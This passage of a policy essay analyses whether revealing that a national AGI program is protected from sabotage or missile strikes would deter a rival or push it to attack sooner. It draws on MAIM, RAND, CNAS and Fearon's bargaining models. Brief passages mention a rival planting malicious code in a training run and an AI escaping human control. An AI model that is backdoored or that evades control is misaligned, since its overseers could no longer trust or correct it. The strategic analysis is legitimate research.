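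Dispersal looks more practical, because developers have commercial reasons to spread their work out anyway. Google reported in 2023 that it had trained the largest version of its Gemini model across several data centers. In November 2025, Microsoft announced that it had linked new AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta to train models together. In such a setup, each site calculates changes to the model from its own share of the data, and the sites then exchange and combine them. The more often they do this, the more they depend on the cables between them.

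Dispersing chips protects a program much better against missiles than against hackers. Suppose a developer divides 500,000 chips equally among five sites and an attack destroys two. The remaining 300,000 chips can continue, and the rest of the training run takes about two-thirds longer. If all the chips had been in one place, the run would have ended. But a saboteur who corrupts the software coordinating the five sites could disrupt all of them at once. The developer also can't replace lost chips quickly if the rival can interfere with the supply.

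Wildeford and Delaney expect this kind of computing to keep spreading, which would make AI projects harder to find and to destroy. A defender of MAIM, replying beneath their essay, accepted that less centralized computing could undermine mutual vulnerability, but suggested that states might agree to keep their computing power centralized. For now, a large project in a known place is probably vulnerable, though this is less clear for a country with many big sites, enough spare chips and some warning.

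### The CNAS study of stopping a Chinese program

Much of this debate is about the possibility that China would sabotage an American project. Jacob Stokes, a former national security official in the Obama administration, considers American sabotage of a Chinese project in *Superpowers and AGI*, a CNAS study published in August 2026.

The summary that CNAS published with the study makes nine recommendations, and bombing China isn't among them, although the press article *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes* (Wilkins, 2026) summarized the idea as bombing Chinese data centers "to smithereens". The closest recommendation is an exercise on when and how the United States might intervene. Others include tracking progress toward AGI, opening diplomatic channels with China, and preparing to steal or reverse engineer Chinese AGI if China gets there first.

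Stokes does consider strikes, in a scenario where China makes a surprise breakthrough and is close to AGI, or has already achieved it, while the United States lags behind. He wants the American government to examine whether diplomacy, espionage, cyberattacks or military force could stop China. The military options include preventive strikes on the data centers that would train and run the system. He notes that conventional weapons can destroy data centers, so he doesn't share the RAND critics' pessimism about physical attack, at least for the sites that matter most.

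His warnings also bear on whether the threat is real. He warns that bombing would cross a threshold the two countries have never crossed and could lead to a general war. The government would first have to work out which facilities to attack and with what weapons. At an online event in September, he said that the Defense Department and the National Security Agency should begin assessing what intelligence would justify such an attack. Stokes regards cyberattacks as less dangerous, and Wilkins quotes him as writing that they "might not provoke large-scale retaliation".

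Stokes also questions the reasons for attacking. He argues that AGI would not automatically bring geopolitical dominance, because a state would still have to turn it into wealth and power. AGI might also arrive gradually, with no observable moment when it happens, which again raises the threshold problem. And he describes AGI as a rising priority in China but not yet the central goal it is in Silicon Valley. An American president who could bomb a Chinese program might therefore still be unsure that bombing it was necessary.

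If American agencies still need to begin this work, the United States probably has no detailed plan for such a strike, though a secret one could exist. Think tanks have started running exercises on the general problem. RAND's *Infinite Potential* covers six runs of an exercise in which participants faced an AI crisis and recommended a response to the president.

William Hartung, an arms analyst at the Project on Government Oversight in Washington, warned that strikes on Chinese data centers could start a war between two nuclear powers. He called it "the height of recklessness" to attack them over how China might use them. Chinese-language commentary was similar but angrier. 华侨网's *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议“军事打击”中国数据中心* (2026) conceded that a think tank does not make American policy, but complained that discussing such strikes in public worsens the atmosphere. It also objected to treating a hypothetical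 technology as grounds for attacking civilian infrastructure. In 看看新闻全球眼's *人工智能专家：妄言攻击中国数据中心因为美国急了* (2026), Peng Jiahao, a researcher at the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, attributed the proposal to American anxiety.

These objections are about the consequences of a strike and whether it would be justified, so they apply whether or not the bombs would work. If American leaders already share Hartung's view, they wouldn't order a strike anyway, and a Chinese announcement about bunkers would only give them another reason not to. The announcement would matter more to leaders who had accepted the risk of war and were still deciding whether a strike would succeed.

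### What a disclosure could take away

The answer varies across the rungs of the escalation ladder. The judgments in the table are inferences from the evidence above, based on the assumption that the rival is a major power and believes the disclosure.

| Rung | Does the rival have a usable threat today? | What a disclosure of protection could take away |
|---|---|---|
| Espionage | Yes, especially against American laboratories | Very little, although tighter security could close off some sources |
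| Covert sabotage | Probably, with modest risk of retaliation | Potentially a lot, but the state would struggle to prove that it had no compromised staff or software |
| Overt cyberattack | Probably, but retaliation could be severe | Confidence that an attack would cause a long delay, if the program has backup power and spare sites |
| Physical attack | Against a few large sites, if the rival accepts the risk of war; not against hundreds | A lot if the program used to depend on one site, and little if it was already widely dispersed |
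| Wider hostilities | Yes, at the risk of general war | Nothing directly, because the targets lie outside the program |

Covert sabotage is probably a rival's most valuable threat, because it takes few resources and is easy to deny. It is also the threat that a disclosure is least likely to remove convincingly. A state can show inspectors a bunker or a second data center, but it can't prove that none of its engineers works for a foreign government. It can most visibly remove the threat of physical attack, which a rival was less likely to carry out anyway.

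Theft could also remain possible after a program reveals that it can survive attack. The defender of MAIM who replied to Wildeford and Delaney argued that stealing a model's weights is a kind of maiming attack, since it narrows the gap between the two states. A program with a dozen well-defended sites may be no harder to copy than one with a single site, so a rival that could no longer stop the program might still keep up with it through theft.

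The effect of a disclosure also depends on how vulnerable the program was beforehand. If it was vulnerable until recently, the new protection took away a real option for sabotage, and the rival learns this from the disclosure. If the state is exaggerating its protection, the disclosure could discourage an attack that would have worked. But if the program was already hard to stop, the disclosure removes no working deterrent, because the state knew about its own protection and wasn't held back by fear of sabotage. The rival loses only its mistaken belief that it could have intervened, though a government that has been counting on that option may still react strongly.

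## When would revealed protection persuade a rival not to attack?

Revealing protection is most likely to prevent an attack when the rival would otherwise have struck and now expects an attack to fail. The argument is simplest when the protection is already finished, because the rival can no longer strike before it is complete.

### The rival's choice

Suppose, for illustration, that a rival would lose *L* = 100 if a dangerous AI program succeeded, and thinks there is a 60% chance that a particular program is dangerous (*q* = 0.6). The rival would lose *C* = 30 by striking, and the strike would stop the program with probability *p*. Assume for now that the rival must either strike at once or never strike.

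If the rival holds back, its expected loss is *q × L*, or 60. If it strikes, it incurs *C* and still suffers *L* if the program is dangerous and the strike fails, so its expected loss is *C* + *q* × (1 − *p*) × *L*. The earlier rule therefore applies with *L* in place of *V*, and striking is better when *C* is less than *p × q × L*.

At *p* = 0.6, the rival's expected loss is 30 + 24 = 54 if it strikes and 60 if it holds back, so it strikes. If the state then reveals its finished protection and *p* falls to 0.2, the expected loss from striking rises to 30 + 48 = 78. Holding back still means a loss of 60, so the rival doesn't strike. Any *p* below 0.5 would have deterred it, so the protection doesn't have to be close to perfect.

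### Mueller's three ways to avert an attack

In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller, one of the RAND critics of MAIM, groups the ways to avert preventive attacks on AGI development into three approaches. A state can protect its program, threaten to punish an attacker, or make peace more attractive. The table applies these approaches to the example, which does not come from Mueller.

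| Approach | What it changes | When the rival stops wanting to strike |
|---|---|---|
| Protect and preempt | The chance that a strike succeeds | *p* falls from 0.6 to below 0.5 |
| Threaten and respond | The cost of striking | *C* rises from 30 to above 36 |
| Reassure and reward | How likely or how harmful the danger seems | *q* falls from 0.6 to below 0.5, or *L* from 100 to below about 83 |

Mueller divides protection into active defenses that intercept an attack, concealment and deception that disrupt the attacker's targeting, hardening, and enough spare capacity to absorb damage and rebuild.

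Protection has an advantage over threats of retaliation because it mostly doesn't depend on what a government decides to do after an attack. A rival may doubt that the government would retaliate, but a second data center is already in place. However, the state must pay for protection up front, and protective measures can slow research. Mueller observes that this delay will seem more serious to a government that puts a high value on reaching AGI first. The states with the most to fear from sabotage may therefore be reluctant to protect themselves against it.

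He also counts attacks on the rival's offensive capabilities as part of this approach, because they too make a later strike less likely to succeed. Such attacks between the United States and China could start the war that protection was supposed to prevent.

Threats of retaliation may be cheaper than protection, because the United States already pays for a military designed to fight China. But Mueller doubts that threatening to damage the attacker's AI sector would be enough, because a state that is losing the race might willingly give up its own program to stop the leader's. Threats also do little to deter an attacker that expects to remain anonymous. Putting AI facilities near civilians would make threats more credible, because a strike would be more likely to escalate. Hendrycks and his co-authors instead recommend keeping facilities away from civilians, because they want sabotage to remain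 possible without a wider war.

Reassurance could include joint AI development, openness about a state's intentions, or even deliberately leaving AI infrastructure vulnerable. Mueller acknowledges that a state cannot maximize both protection and reassurance through vulnerability. But he thinks most protective measures would not threaten rivals much, since they add little offensive power. A supporter of MAIM could reply that the offensive power comes from the AI program being protected. Mueller's point is therefore more convincing about the defenses themselves than about the AI they allow a state to finish developing.

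### What the protective strategies would reveal

In the example, *p* is the rival's estimate. Protection that the rival doesn't know about may limit the damage from an attack, but it cannot discourage one. Mueller therefore wants attacks to "appear unlikely to succeed". But his protective measures include concealment and deception, and he discusses transparency mainly as reassurance. His framework doesn't specify how much of the protection to reveal.

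The AGI Rideout strategy, which Frelinger and Mueller published in April 2026, builds on the protective approach. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and responding afterward. Under the strategy, a resilient AI ecosystem would help deter conflict and keep American research going through disruption. The United States would also develop ways to counter rivals' rapidly changing AI-enabled military capabilities. These countermeasures could discourage American attacks as well as Chinese ones, because a state that can cope with its rival's new weapons has less reason to sabotage the program that produces them. In the example, resilience lowers the rival's *p*, while countermeasures lower the state's own *L*. RAND's summary does not mention plans to publicize the protection, though rivals would have to know about it to be deterred.

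In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr proposes an alternative to MAIM called "Resilient Equilibrium". It combines mutual restraint, better intelligence, enough investment to avoid falling decisively behind, and resilience, which he considers the most important part. The United States would hide, disperse, defend and harden its AI infrastructure so that nobody could strike it preemptively. It would also prepare the rest of society for disruption, for example by protecting critical infrastructure and training the population. Mazarr wants an attacker to expect retaliation as well as failure, in keeping with his objection that MAIM inverts Cold War deterrence.

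Mazarr proposes that the United States publicly adopt a formal doctrine against preempting the other side's AI progress, and offer transparency and assurances about its posture. He concedes that such promises would not be enough by themselves because the two countries trust each other so little. He does not propose publishing the details of the protection, which would defeat the purpose of hiding it.

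Hiding a program can also cause an attack. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a state that has begun to conceal its most advanced work. Its rival wrongly concludes that a data center is training the leading system and considers firing missiles at it. The hidden program would survive the strike, but the strike might still start a war.

One compromise is to reveal how well the program would survive an attack but keep the means of survival secret. *AI Security Priorities* recommends something similar for threats of retaliation, with a detailed internal policy and a short, deliberately less specific public statement. A state could likewise announce that it could lose any two sites and resume training within a month, but keep the locations of its spare sites secret. The rival would learn what matters to its decision but would have fewer details to check.

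### How much does the rival have to believe?

The rival does not need to be sure that the disclosure is true. Suppose it thinks *p* is 0.2 if the protection works as described and 0.6 if it does not, and that the probability that it works is *b*. Its overall estimate of *p* is then 0.6 − 0.4*b*, which falls below 0.5 once *b* is above 25%. The rival would therefore not attack even if it thought there was a 70% chance that the state was bluffing.

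A rival that was more confident of success before the disclosure would be harder to persuade. If it had put its chance of success at 0.9, it would hold off only if it thought the disclosure was more than 57% likely to be true. A foreign agency with people inside the laboratory might well be this confident, and would probably trust their reports over a public statement.

### Does the protection cover every kind of attack?

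A believable disclosure may still cover only some rungs of the escalation ladder. Mueller points out that denial works only if the attacker has something substantial to lose by trying. If it would lose almost nothing, even a tiny chance of success may justify an attempt. Suppose the rival would lose only 2 by attempting covert sabotage, compared with 30 for a missile strike. Covert sabotage is then worthwhile whenever its chance of success is above about 3%, and a bunker would not change that. Mueller also warns that protecting only some weak points may be of little value, because the attacker can choose the others.

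When an attack would otherwise lose the rival little, the state can raise the expected loss by getting better at identifying who carried it out. If the risk of exposure raised the rival's expected loss from sabotage from 2 to 12, the rival would need more than a 20% chance of success to justify attacking. Mueller regards the ability to identify attackers as unequivocally desirable because it supports deterrence without threatening a peaceful rival.

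Delaney raises the harder problem that China could insert malicious code into an American training run, or simply claim to have done so, and the United States might then be unable to trust its own models for military work. Backup sites would not help, because they would hold copies of the same suspect model. To answer such a claim, the developers would need convincing evidence that no one had tampered with the model.

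Partial protection could still be valuable. If it prevents missile strikes but not covert sabotage, it removes the attacks most likely to start a major war. Covert sabotage may also do less damage than missile strikes, although Mueller cautions that small conflicts can grow into large ones.

### Could the rival live with the program's success?

A sufficiently frightened rival might attack even if it expected to fail. With finished protection and *p* at 0.2, striking becomes worthwhile once *L* exceeds 250. If leaders expect the program to end their state and put *L* at 400, striking lowers their expected loss from 240 to 222, even though four strikes in five would fail. Mueller gives the example of Japan in 1941, when strategic desperation led to a disastrous war, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might feel similarly desperate.

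The political scientist James Fearon gives a reason for them to be less desperate. In another chapter of the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that AGI will not undo nuclear deterrence. A nuclear state can destroy an attacker's cities without first defeating its army, so its survival no longer depends on having the larger economy or the better weapons. North Korea has a tiny economy, but its nuclear forces make it quite secure against a US invasion. A state with AGI would remain vulnerable to nuclear retaliation unless it had either a first strike that could disarm its enemy or a nearly perfect defense.

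A disarming strike would have to destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden weapons almost at once. Fearon stresses that thousands of uncertain steps would all have to go right, and that nobody could test the whole operation beforehand. So even a brilliant AI planner couldn't give its leaders a reliable estimate of the chance of success. The defender could also add decoys, or keep missile submarines in a large lake such as Baikal, out of reach of enemy submarine hunters. A cyberattack might disable the defender's command system, but probably only temporarily, and the defender could isolate more of that system from outside networks.

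A perfect defense faces even greater obstacles. A country could overwhelm a missile shield with decoys and with weapons that change course unpredictably. If that failed, it could smuggle a bomb across the border or send one into a harbor on an underwater drone.

*AI and Grand Strategy*, from the think tank CSIS, also concludes that Chinese AI dominance would not be an existential threat to the United States, because the US has a nuclear deterrent. Rodriguez, summarizing an interview about AI and nuclear war, calls that deterrent the ultimate check on AI-driven power. Rodriguez identifies the digital networks that connect leaders to their weapons as the weak point, since command bunkers 700 meters underground are useless if orders can't get out.

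The main objection is that AI might find weaknesses faster than a state could fix them. According to *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025), even modest changes to American nuclear warheads typically take a decade. The forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* argues that technology used to advance slowly enough to give rivals time to secure their nuclear forces, and that self-improving AI could take away that time. But the attacker would need time too. Fearon notes that an AI-designed weapon still requires factories, production processes and thousands of decisions by the armed forces that adopt it. Some defensive measures, such as decoys, may also be much quicker than redesigning a warhead. The objection is strongest if AI speeds up manufacturing as well as design.

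Even if Fearon is right, the rival's leaders might not agree with him. Delaney, who also expects that superintelligence would have difficulty overcoming nuclear deterrence, still thinks there is about a 70% chance that China would expect near-total disempowerment if the United States alone had superintelligence. Fearon's argument also covers only part of what a rival might fear. He says he has no considered view on AI systems that themselves threaten security. A nuclear arsenal would not deter an AI that had escaped human control, so it would do little to reassure a rival that mainly feared a loss of control.

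Fearon accepts that AGI could help a country seize marginal territory even from a nuclear power, so his argument would lower *L* without bringing it to zero. The rival wouldn't strike even an unprotected program if *L* fell below 83, and it would strike even a protected one if *L* were above 250. The disclosure changes the decision only when *L* is between these values, so it works best on a rival that is worried about the program but does not expect it to be fatal.

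A rival might also accept the program's success because it expected to catch up. Mueller suggests that China could be content to let the Americans reach AGI first before copying their work and putting it to better use. Such a strategy would depend heavily on espionage. If the disclosure convinced China that it could no longer steal American models, China might lose this reason to accept the program's success.

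### A rival that is deterred but still afraid

In the original example, the rival's best option cost 54 before the disclosure and 60 afterward. The protection prevented an attack by leaving the rival worse off, which also gave it more reason to look for alternatives. Suppose the rival could spend 20 on new weapons or its own AI program, reducing its loss from a dangerous American program from 100 to 60. The total cost would be 20 + 36 = 56. Striking was slightly better than this before the disclosure, but arming is now better than either striking or doing nothing, so the disclosure leads to an arms race instead of an attack.

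In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, pimpale considers how a state might respond if AI threatened its nuclear forces. The options include building more nuclear weapons, acquiring "doomsday" weapons such as salted bombs or bioweapons, negotiating treaties, and attacking the AI program. Protecting the program blocks only the last of these. Fearon also expects a state to respond if AI weakens its ability to retaliate, and warns that an arms race to restore that ability could be dangerous as well as costly.

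Whether the arms race is better than the attack depends on what the rival builds. More submarines would be expensive, but they could make the rival less afraid by making its ability to retaliate more secure. A rushed AI program could be worse for everyone. *Demonstrating Restraint* warns that frightened governments might develop and deploy AI more recklessly to keep up with the United States. A state that protected its program from sabotage could then face a greater risk of a rival losing control of its own AI.

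This problem goes away only if the rival's fear falls. *Demonstrating Restraint* argues that even partial reassurance could prevent a preventive war, because a rival may already doubt that AI can deliver dominance, that the United States is close to achieving it, or that Americans would use it to destroy other states. If reassurance lowered *q* from 0.6 to 0.4 in the example, the rival's expected loss would be 40 from doing nothing and 44 from arming, so it would neither arm nor strike. At this level of fear, it would leave even an unprotected program alone, and protection would serve as insurance in case the fear returned.

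*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes reassuring rivals with guarantees that a state's AI development will not undermine their nuclear deterrents, even if the overall balance of power shifts. For those who would rather have the United States race than accept MAIM, Delaney recommends combining hardened data centers with commitments that make China less afraid of being crushed. Mueller says the leader in the race should also avoid overselling what AGI could do. The American government has limited control over this, because AI companies have a strong incentive to make large claims to investors, and Chinese leaders can hear those claims too.

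## When would it push a rival to attack sooner?

Protection is most likely to bring an attack forward when a rival learns about it before it works. Suppose a state announces a bunker that will open in three years, or its rival spots the excavation by satellite. The rival can still attack as easily as before, but now knows that attacking will get harder. Hendrycks and colleagues warn that the mere pursuit of an AI breakthrough could tempt rivals "to act before their window closes". Protection can also close that window, and might do so years before any breakthrough.

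### Why a promise would not be enough

The disclosing state could try to calm its rival by promising never to use its protected program for dominance. War harms both sides, so there should usually be some bargain that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asks why states sometimes fail to reach one. They may have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. They may also be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain, which Fearon calls a commitment problem and uses to explain preventive war.

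In his model, a rising state and a declining state divide something valuable in every period. The rising state makes a demand, and the declining state either accepts it or goes to war. Suppose, for illustration, that the prize is worth 1 a year and that both states value each year's share at 90% of the previous year's, so the prize is worth 10 in total. The rising state would have a 30% chance of winning a war this year and a 60% chance from next year onward, and the declining state would lose 2 from the fighting itself.

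If the declining state fights now, it expects 70% of 10, minus 2, which is 5. If it accepts peace, it can get at most the whole prize this year, worth 1. But from next year, the rising state can demand 0.8 a year, because the declining state would do no better by fighting. The remaining 0.2 a year is worth 1.8 today, so peace is worth at most 2.8 and the declining state fights.

A permanent split that gave the declining state 0.6 a year would have been worth 6 to it and 4 to the rising state. If war also costs the rising state 2, the rising state expects only 1 from fighting this year, so both would prefer the split. But a year later the rising state could demand more, and no higher authority could stop it. In general, the declining state fights when *δw₂* − *w₁* exceeds *k*(1 − *δ*)², where *w₁* and *w₂* are the rising state's chances of winning now and later, *k* is the declining state's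 cost of war, and *δ* is the value of next year's share relative to this year's. If the rising state's chance of winning grew only from 30% to 35%, peace could be worth 5.05 to the declining state, just enough to prevent the war.

The declining state in this model fights because it fears the peace it would have to accept later. It does not expect to be attacked, and it may understand the other side's motives perfectly well. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint in the Balkans to avoid a war, but once it was stronger it would have had a strong incentive to push harder there. Such a promise was too obviously unenforceable to be worth proposing.

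*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the speed of a shift in power matters as well as its size. Bargaining breaks down when power shifts by more in one period than the two sides would save by not fighting. In one version of the model, war destroys a fraction *d* of the prize, and the rising state's chance of winning jumps by *Δ*. A sufficiently patient declining state fights if *Δ*(1 − *d*) exceeds *d*. If war would destroy 20% of the prize, a jump of more than 25 percentage points is enough to make that state fight.

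The forum post *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence. A country that breaks a treaty today may lose trade and allies, but one with overwhelming power would have little to fear from others' disapproval. Other countries might gladly accept a neighbor with superintelligence if they were certain it would respect them and share its wealth, but they can't accept having to rely on its goodwill.

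Protection makes this problem arise earlier. While a program is still vulnerable, the rival can enforce a promise of restraint by threatening sabotage. Once the protection works, the rival can no longer do so, even if superintelligence is still years away. The shift in power that matters to the rival may therefore come when a bunker starts operating.

Two remedies could work in principle. Fearon notes that a rising state may gain by giving up some of its new strength, as European powers sometimes did when they let others take compensating territory. Delaney suggests that the United States could train its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments, and to block attempts to build a replacement without this safeguard. That would make the promise harder to break, though Delaney doubts that the United States would want to limit itself so strictly. The rival would also need a way to check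 that the safeguard existed.

### What changes if the rival can wait

In the example from the last section, the rival loses 100 if a dangerous program succeeds, thinks this program has a 60% chance of being dangerous, and loses 30 by striking. A strike works with probability *p* = 0.6. The rival had to strike at once or never, and striking was better, with an expected loss of 54 instead of 60.

Now suppose the rival can wait, learn whether the program is dangerous, and strike only if it is. If the program is harmless (a 40% chance), the rival loses nothing. If it is dangerous, the rival strikes and expects to lose 30 + 0.4 × 100 = 70. Its expected loss from waiting is therefore 0.6 × 70 = 42. This is 12 less than its expected loss from striking now, because waiting avoids losing 30 on an attack in the 40% of cases where the program is harmless.

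Then the state announces protection that will cut *p* to 0.2. A later strike would bring a loss of 30 and still leave an expected loss of 80, for a total of 110. The rival would lose only 100 by doing nothing, so it would not strike later even if it knew the program was dangerous. Waiting now has an expected loss of 60, so striking at once, with an expected loss of 54, becomes the best choice.

| State of the protection | *p* now | *p* later | Loss from striking now | Loss from waiting | Best choice |
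|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None planned | 0.6 | 0.6 | 54 | 42 | Wait, and strike if the program proves dangerous |
| Announced, not yet working | 0.6 | 0.2 | 54 | 60 | Strike now |
| Already working | 0.2 | 0.2 | 78 | 60 | Never strike |

The same protection can therefore prevent an attack if it already works when the rival hears of it, or provoke one if it doesn't work yet. Announcing it too early is especially bad for a state whose program is harmless, because the rival would otherwise have waited, learned that the program was harmless and left it alone. The rival would have attacked a dangerous program anyway, only later.

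Weaker protection might not provoke an earlier attack. If the announced measures would cut *p* only to 0.5, the rival would lose 48 by waiting and would still prefer to wait. It would do better to strike at once if it expected *p* to fall below 0.4.

Credibility also has a different effect. When protection already works, the rival in the example holds back if it gives the disclosure more than a 25% chance of being true. But while protection is still being built, being believed makes the state a target. Let *b* be the rival's estimate of the chance that the protection will work as promised, and assume it will learn whether it does before deciding on a later strike. The rival's expected loss from waiting is then 42 + 18*b*, so it strikes at once only if *b* is above two-thirds. A plan that seems overambitious is therefore less provocative than one with funding and a good engineering record.

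This assumes that the rival would learn the truth in time. If it has only a chance *r* of doing so, and otherwise discovers a dangerous program too late, its expected loss from waiting is 60 − 18*r* even with no protection planned. The rival waits only if *r* is above one-third. Below that level, it would already have attacked, so the announcement would change nothing. Delaney's discussion of the speed of AI progress suggests that *r* might be high enough if progress takes months to years, which would leave China time to notice and respond. If AI improves too suddenly, China may notice too late, and if it improves too slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive lead. But Delaney points out that many influential people in China doubt that today's language models can lead to superintelligence, so they might misjudge even a program they could see quite well.

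The example also assumes that a successful strike ends the danger for good. But the state might rebuild, perhaps inside the bunker that the rival wanted to prevent. If there is more than a one-in-six chance that a successful strike would only delay the program in this way, striking now is no longer better than doing nothing. The chance may well be higher than that, given the doubts about whether sabotage can stop a program for long. An early strike might also convince a peaceful state that it needs superintelligence for its own safety. Leaders who consider these risks have much less reason to strike early.

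### How long would the danger last?

The danger of an early attack lasts from when the rival learns that protection is coming until the protection works. Israeli leaders feared the end of such a period when they warned that Iran's nuclear program might enter a "zone of immunity". The period may be long for an AI program, since burying a frontier data center could take several times as long as building an ordinary one.

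But a long construction time doesn't always make an early attack more likely. Protection gives the rival a reason to attack early only if it will be working by the time the rival would otherwise want to strike. If a bunker will take ten years and the rival expects to learn within three whether the program is dangerous, it can wait for the answer and still attack an unprotected site. A two-year project could be more likely to provoke an early attack because it would finish before the rival found out.

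The rival also doesn't have to attack on the day of the announcement. Suppose it knows when the bunker will open and has a 50% chance of learning the truth before then. If it waits until just before the opening, its expected loss is 42 if it has learned the truth and 54 if it hasn't, for an average of 48, which is better than attacking immediately. The pressure to attack should therefore be greatest shortly before completion, unless the rival doesn't know the completion date. A rival that fears the bunker could open any day has to consider that it may have little time left to attack.

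This gives the state an incentive to lie about its progress. Fearon observes that states sometimes exaggerate their capabilities and sometimes conceal them, depending on which helps. A state with a half-built bunker would like its rival to believe either that the bunker is complete or that it doesn't exist. The rival knows this, so it may suspect that an announcement that the bunker is ready is just an attempt to avoid an attack during the last few months of construction. If the rival is sure that the protection will work eventually but thinks there is less than a 25% chance that it works already, it still strikes.

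Proving the claim could also be dangerous. Fearon describes a similar difficulty before the Russo-Japanese War of 1904. Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while the Japanese chief of staff thought Japan had about an even chance if it attacked immediately. Japan might have gained concessions by showing Russia its strength, but Russia had no reason to believe mere announcements, and explaining the war plan could have ruined it. A state that opened an unfinished site to inspectors would similarly show its rival how much time remained, and perhaps which parts were still exposed.

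Gradual dispersal may avoid the worst of this because there is no single opening day for the rival to strike before. Suppose a state adds sites steadily, so that *p* falls by 0.05 every six months, from 0.6 to 0.2 over four years. In each six-month period, the rival has a 30% chance of learning whether the program is dangerous. If it waits six months, *p* falls to 0.55 and the expected loss from striking without knowing the truth rises from 54 to 57. But the chance of learning the truth lowers the expected loss by 0.3 × 12 = 3.6, to 53.4, so waiting is slightly better than striking now.

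The same comparison favors waiting for another six months. By then *p* is 0.5, and striking without knowing the truth is no better than doing nothing. Up to that point, the rival never had a good reason to attack on suspicion alone. If a bunker had instead cut *p* from 0.6 to 0.2 overnight, a rival that was still uncertain on the last day before the drop would have attacked.

Powell discusses a comparable result about territory, in which Fearon showed that a state may keep making small concessions as long as each one changes the balance of power only slightly. If one concession includes a mountain pass that gives the other side a sudden military advantage, bargaining can end in war. Applying this result to data centers is an inference, and it has limits. A rival that learns very slowly, with only a 5% chance of learning the truth every six months, has little to gain by waiting and would do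 better to strike at once. Dispersal can also cause a sudden shift in power, for example when separate sites first become able to continue a training run without their main hub.

Whether the rival attacks also depends on how dangerous it thinks the program is. If it thought there was only a 45% chance that the program was dangerous, its expected loss would be 48 from striking now and 45 from never striking, so even a bunker about to open wouldn't provoke an attack. Building protection is therefore least likely to provoke an attack before anyone is very worried. But news of the protection may itself make the rival more worried. If it raised the rival's estimate from 45% to 60%, the rival would attack the program instead of accepting it.

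The disclosing state also knows the construction schedule, and if it expects an attack before the work is finished, it may consider disabling the rival's missiles or hackers first. Powell treats preemptive attack as another commitment problem, because a state that chooses to negotiate gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which shifts power toward the opponent. Suppose each side's chance of winning is 50%, rising by 15 points if it attacks first and falling by 15 if it is attacked. If war would destroy 20% of the prize, each state expects 52% of the prize from attacking first, and no division can give both that much. Protection meant to make the state safer could then give both sides a reason to attack first.

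### What happened in the Two Moonshots exercise?

No published exercise appears to have tested how officials would react to a half-protected AI program. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes the closest one, in which participants faced a deadline. In its Two Moonshots scenario, American intelligence agencies reported that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion on a program to achieve AGI within 12 months. In the next turn, a leading American AI company said it had already crossed what it regarded as the AGI threshold and asked for direct government support.

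Girven says each session in the wider series of exercises lasts two hours. In each of the six runs, a simulated national security adviser led the discussion, and participants considered options from their staffs.

Many of their recommendations concerned American progress. Participants often favored capital investment and looser energy rules, and some suggested giving AI companies access to sensitive or even classified data. They also wanted the government to be able to judge quickly whether the claims about AGI were true and whether being first would bring a lasting advantage.

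Participants' views on China depended on what they feared most. Those who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity tended to recommend countering China's AI progress or speeding up America's. Those who emphasized safety were more willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Participants who thought AGI would give an advantage to whoever built it first wanted a more aggressive response, so fast that the government would have had to bypass its normal procedures.

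RAND's summary doesn't mention sabotage or military strikes. "Countering" China's progress could include sabotage, but it could also mean tighter controls on chip exports. According to the summary, participants weighed options that might help American AI but undermine stability between the two countries, and how seriously they took those options depended on how much they thought being first would matter.

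The exercise suggests that American officials facing a 12-month deadline would disagree about how much time they had, and that those who thought it was running out would push for faster and riskier action. It offers no direct evidence that protecting a program would provoke an attack, because it tested reactions to a crash program and the scenario did not say that China was hardening or dispersing anything. An announcement that the Chinese program would be safe from attack in six months might strengthen the case for acting quickly, or it might persuade other officials that negotiation was now the only option.

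### Would leaders really start a preventive war?

The historical evidence is mixed. Fearon quotes the historian A. J. P. Taylor's claim that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war, but is himself more cautious about 1914. German leaders seem to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, so fear of Russia's growth probably made them more willing to risk war without causing it on its own. Fearon also cites the political scientist Jack Levy, who argues that preventive motives are rarely enough by themselves to cause a war.

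Nuclear weapons make such wars even less attractive. Delaney notes that nuclear-armed rivals have so far avoided major direct conflicts with each other. In the example, even a small risk of nuclear retaliation could easily outweigh the benefit of striking an unfinished program. Covert sabotage carries much less of that risk, so a rival running out of time to attack is more likely to turn to a burst of hacking and tampering than to a missile strike.

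Burdette and Demelash conclude that a preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a state is more likely to start one to preserve its own monopoly on AGI than to prevent a rival's. If so, announcing a bunker may be more dangerous for a trailing state than for the leader, because the leader might see this as its last chance to keep the trailing state from catching up.

A revised version of their paper, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, names four main influences on preventive attack: the expected shift in power, how well preventive measures would work, their drawbacks, and whether conflict with the rival seems inevitable. Unfinished protection mostly affects how well an attack would work, and when. The paper says the risk is highest if leaders expect AGI to bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, particularly if they also expect these to arrive quickly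 and last. Losing the chance to attack would matter much less to leaders who expected none of this.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr expects gradual and uneven progress with no decisive moment. He argues that some fields, such as biology and strategic decision-making, are too complicated for more intelligence to produce proportionate gains. Even where AI helps a lot, people would still have to validate discoveries and manufacture products, which could take years. He adds that, according to most reports, Chinese experts do not currently see a decisive moment approaching and think putting AI to use matters as much as having the best model.

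If he is right, each year's shift in power may be too small to make war worthwhile under Powell's condition. A rival that lost its chance to sabotage a program would still have years to catch up, negotiate or prepare defenses. But protection could arrive suddenly, since a bunker can open on a particular day even if the models inside improve a little every month. Mazarr's strategy includes hardening and dispersal, so a state that adopted it would still have to get through the period when rivals could see the protection coming.

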